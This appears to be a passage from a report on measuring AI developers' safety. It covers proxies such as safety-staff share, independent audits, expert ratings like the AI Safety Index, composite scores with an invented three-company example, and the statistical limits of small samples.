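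Another weakness is that the safety share depends on how a developer labels its staff. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, 50 of them in safety. It then moves 100 people who train its models to follow instructions into a new "alignment" department, which it counts as safety. The safety share rises from 5% to 15%, although the work hasn't changed. The relabelling isn't obviously wrong, but *Safetywashing* found that a common benchmark for this kind of alignment has a correlation of 0.79 with capability.

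Inputs are still the right evidence for claims about inputs. If a developer announces that it will double its spending on safety research, its accounts can show whether it did, as long as it defined safety research beforehand and lets someone check.

### Outside audits and expert ratings

An auditor could see much of what these proxies miss. Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which independent experts get secure access to confidential material, including the inner workings of models, records of decisions and interviews with staff. An auditor could find out how a company protects its model weights, for example, without publishing details that would help a thief. Such audits might replace many of the zeros in the White House study with definite answers.

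The proposal has four levels of assurance. Brundage and colleagues describe the lowest, at which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, as the peak of current practice, and they recommend the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

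A researcher would have to record both how much access an auditor had and what the audit found. Suppose an auditor with little access finds no problems at one developer, while an auditor with deep access finds three at another. Ranking the developers by problems found would favor the first, even though it let its auditor see less.

Audits can also be biased or out of date. A company that pays its auditor and can choose another has some influence over the result, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also warn that changes to a model can make some findings misleading within days or weeks, so a researcher couldn't treat a January audit as evidence about a June model.

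Expert ratings need less access and already cover the main developers. For the Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index, seven researchers and governance experts assessed nine companies in six categories. NDTV reports that Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and Mistral came last. Its article gives conflicting ranks for DeepSeek, implying eighth place in one passage and stating fifth in another.

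The experts used public data and information from the companies. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the institute's survey, so their low ranks may partly reflect how little they disclosed. Mistral said the index didn't suit its approach of publishing models that anyone can download and modify. Mistral has an interest in saying so, but the objection has some merit, because a company that publishes its models' weights can't promise to keep them secure.

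Two of the index's six categories are safety frameworks and information sharing. If a researcher used companies' safety frameworks to measure talk and the index to measure performance, the same documents would count toward both measures. ESG ratings cause the same problem in climate research.

The overall grade can also hide disagreement among the experts. On the usual scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0, a company with four As and three Fs averages about 2.3, a C+, the same as a company with seven C+ grades. Experts might be this divided over whether military work should count against a company. The institute criticised Anthropic in its report for "questionable military engagements", a judgement that depends on values as well as facts. Researchers who use the index should therefore look at each expert's grades.

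### How the ranking changes with the proxy

These problems matter in practice because the proxies can put the same companies in different orders. Here are three invented developers, with their ranks in brackets:

| | Garston | Holt | Ingram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises kept | 18 of 20 (2) | 9 of 12 (3) | 2 of 2 (1) |
| Harmful requests refused | 96% (2) | 99% (1) | 90% (3) |
| Incidents disclosed | 6 (3) | 1 (2) | 0 (1) |
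| Staff in safety | 12% (1) | 5% (3) | 8% (2) |
| Average rank | 2.00 | 2.25 | 1.75 |

Ingram has the best average, although it made only two promises and may not look for incidents. If the researcher leaves out incidents because counting them penalises openness, Garston comes first with an average of 1.67. If the researcher keeps all four measures but gives refusals triple weight because they are closest to what users experience, Holt comes first with an average of 1.83. Each of these choices is defensible, and each developer could advertise the one that puts it first.

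### For and against a composite score

The best argument for combining proxies is that their errors may cancel out. If four proxies each have a correlation of 0.5 with how safe a developer is, and their errors are unrelated, their average has a correlation of about 0.76. A composite is also harder to manipulate, since a developer that hides its incidents would still be scored on the benchmarks and the audit. Politicians and customers are also more likely to read one grade than eight tables.

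But the errors are probably correlated, because promises kept, expert ratings and some measures of staff all favour companies that publish a lot. If the errors of the four proxies had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the composite's correlation with real safety would be only about 0.59. Adding a fifth proxy with the same bias would hardly raise that figure.

A composite score also lets a strength in one area offset a dangerous weakness in another. A large safety team might make up for poorly protected model weights in a developer's score, although the team couldn't undo a theft of the weights.

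Choosing weights for a composite score is also a problem, because real safety is unknown and nobody can test which weights predict it best. Researchers who publish a composite should show the separate results beside it and report how often the ranking changes under other reasonable weights. If the ranking changes as easily as it does for Garston, Holt and Ingram, the separate results are more useful than the composite.

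### Why small samples make this worse

Even with a good proxy, researchers would have very few companies to study. A correlation must reach about 0.58 to be significant with twelve companies, and about 0.67 with the nine in the latest AI Safety Index. If the true correlation between vagueness and a proxy were 0.4, a study of twelve companies would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

A researcher who tries many proxies faces the opposite risk, finding a link by chance. With eight unrelated proxies, the probability of at least one such link is 34% at the 5% significance level, so researchers should choose the proxy before they see the results or publish the results for all of them.

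Wang, Han and colleagues give an example of how small samples can mislead. Across 18 models, they found almost no correlation (+0.02) between how well models recognised harmless behaviour on R-Judge and how well they did on AgentHarm. In the first seven models, the correlation had been −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between avoiding false alarms and refusing harmful tasks. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

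Researchers could get more data about models by testing several from each developer, but they can't add many more developers to the study. A company's safety framework usually covers all its models, so ten models from one developer are still only one observation of how that developer's promises relate to its conduct.

### What researchers can measure without an outcome

Some findings don't require a measure of safety. A researcher can measure how vague a framework is from its text alone, and can identify a broken promise by comparing the promise with evidence of what the company did. In the earlier example, the developer announces six weeks of outside testing but allows only five days, so the announcement is false no matter how dangerous the model turns out to be.

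Finding contradictions between a company's documents requires even less. A company might promise in its framework to have outside tests done before every release, then list only internal tests in the report it publishes with a new model. The contradiction doesn't show which document is wrong, since the company may have left the outside tests out of the report, but it gives a journalist or regulator a precise question to ask.

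A researcher could calculate a gap score for each developer by subtracting a standardised proxy for performance from a standardised talk score, but the score would depend on the choice of proxy, as the ranking does. Like the gap scores in climate research, these scores couldn't show how much the industry as a whole exaggerates.

Researchers also cannot simply add up broken promises. Suppose one developer finishes a test three days late and another cuts outside testing from six weeks to five days. Most people would consider the shortened testing worse, but nobody knows what dangers the testers would have found in the missing weeks, so researchers cannot say how much worse it is.

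Researchers can measure the gap for a single claim if it contains a number that outsiders can test. For example, if a developer claims that its safeguards block 99% of requests for help with weapons, and independent testers find that they block 90% of the same kind of requests, the gap is 9 percentage points. But researchers couldn't combine those 9 points with a missed deadline into a meaningful total for the developer.
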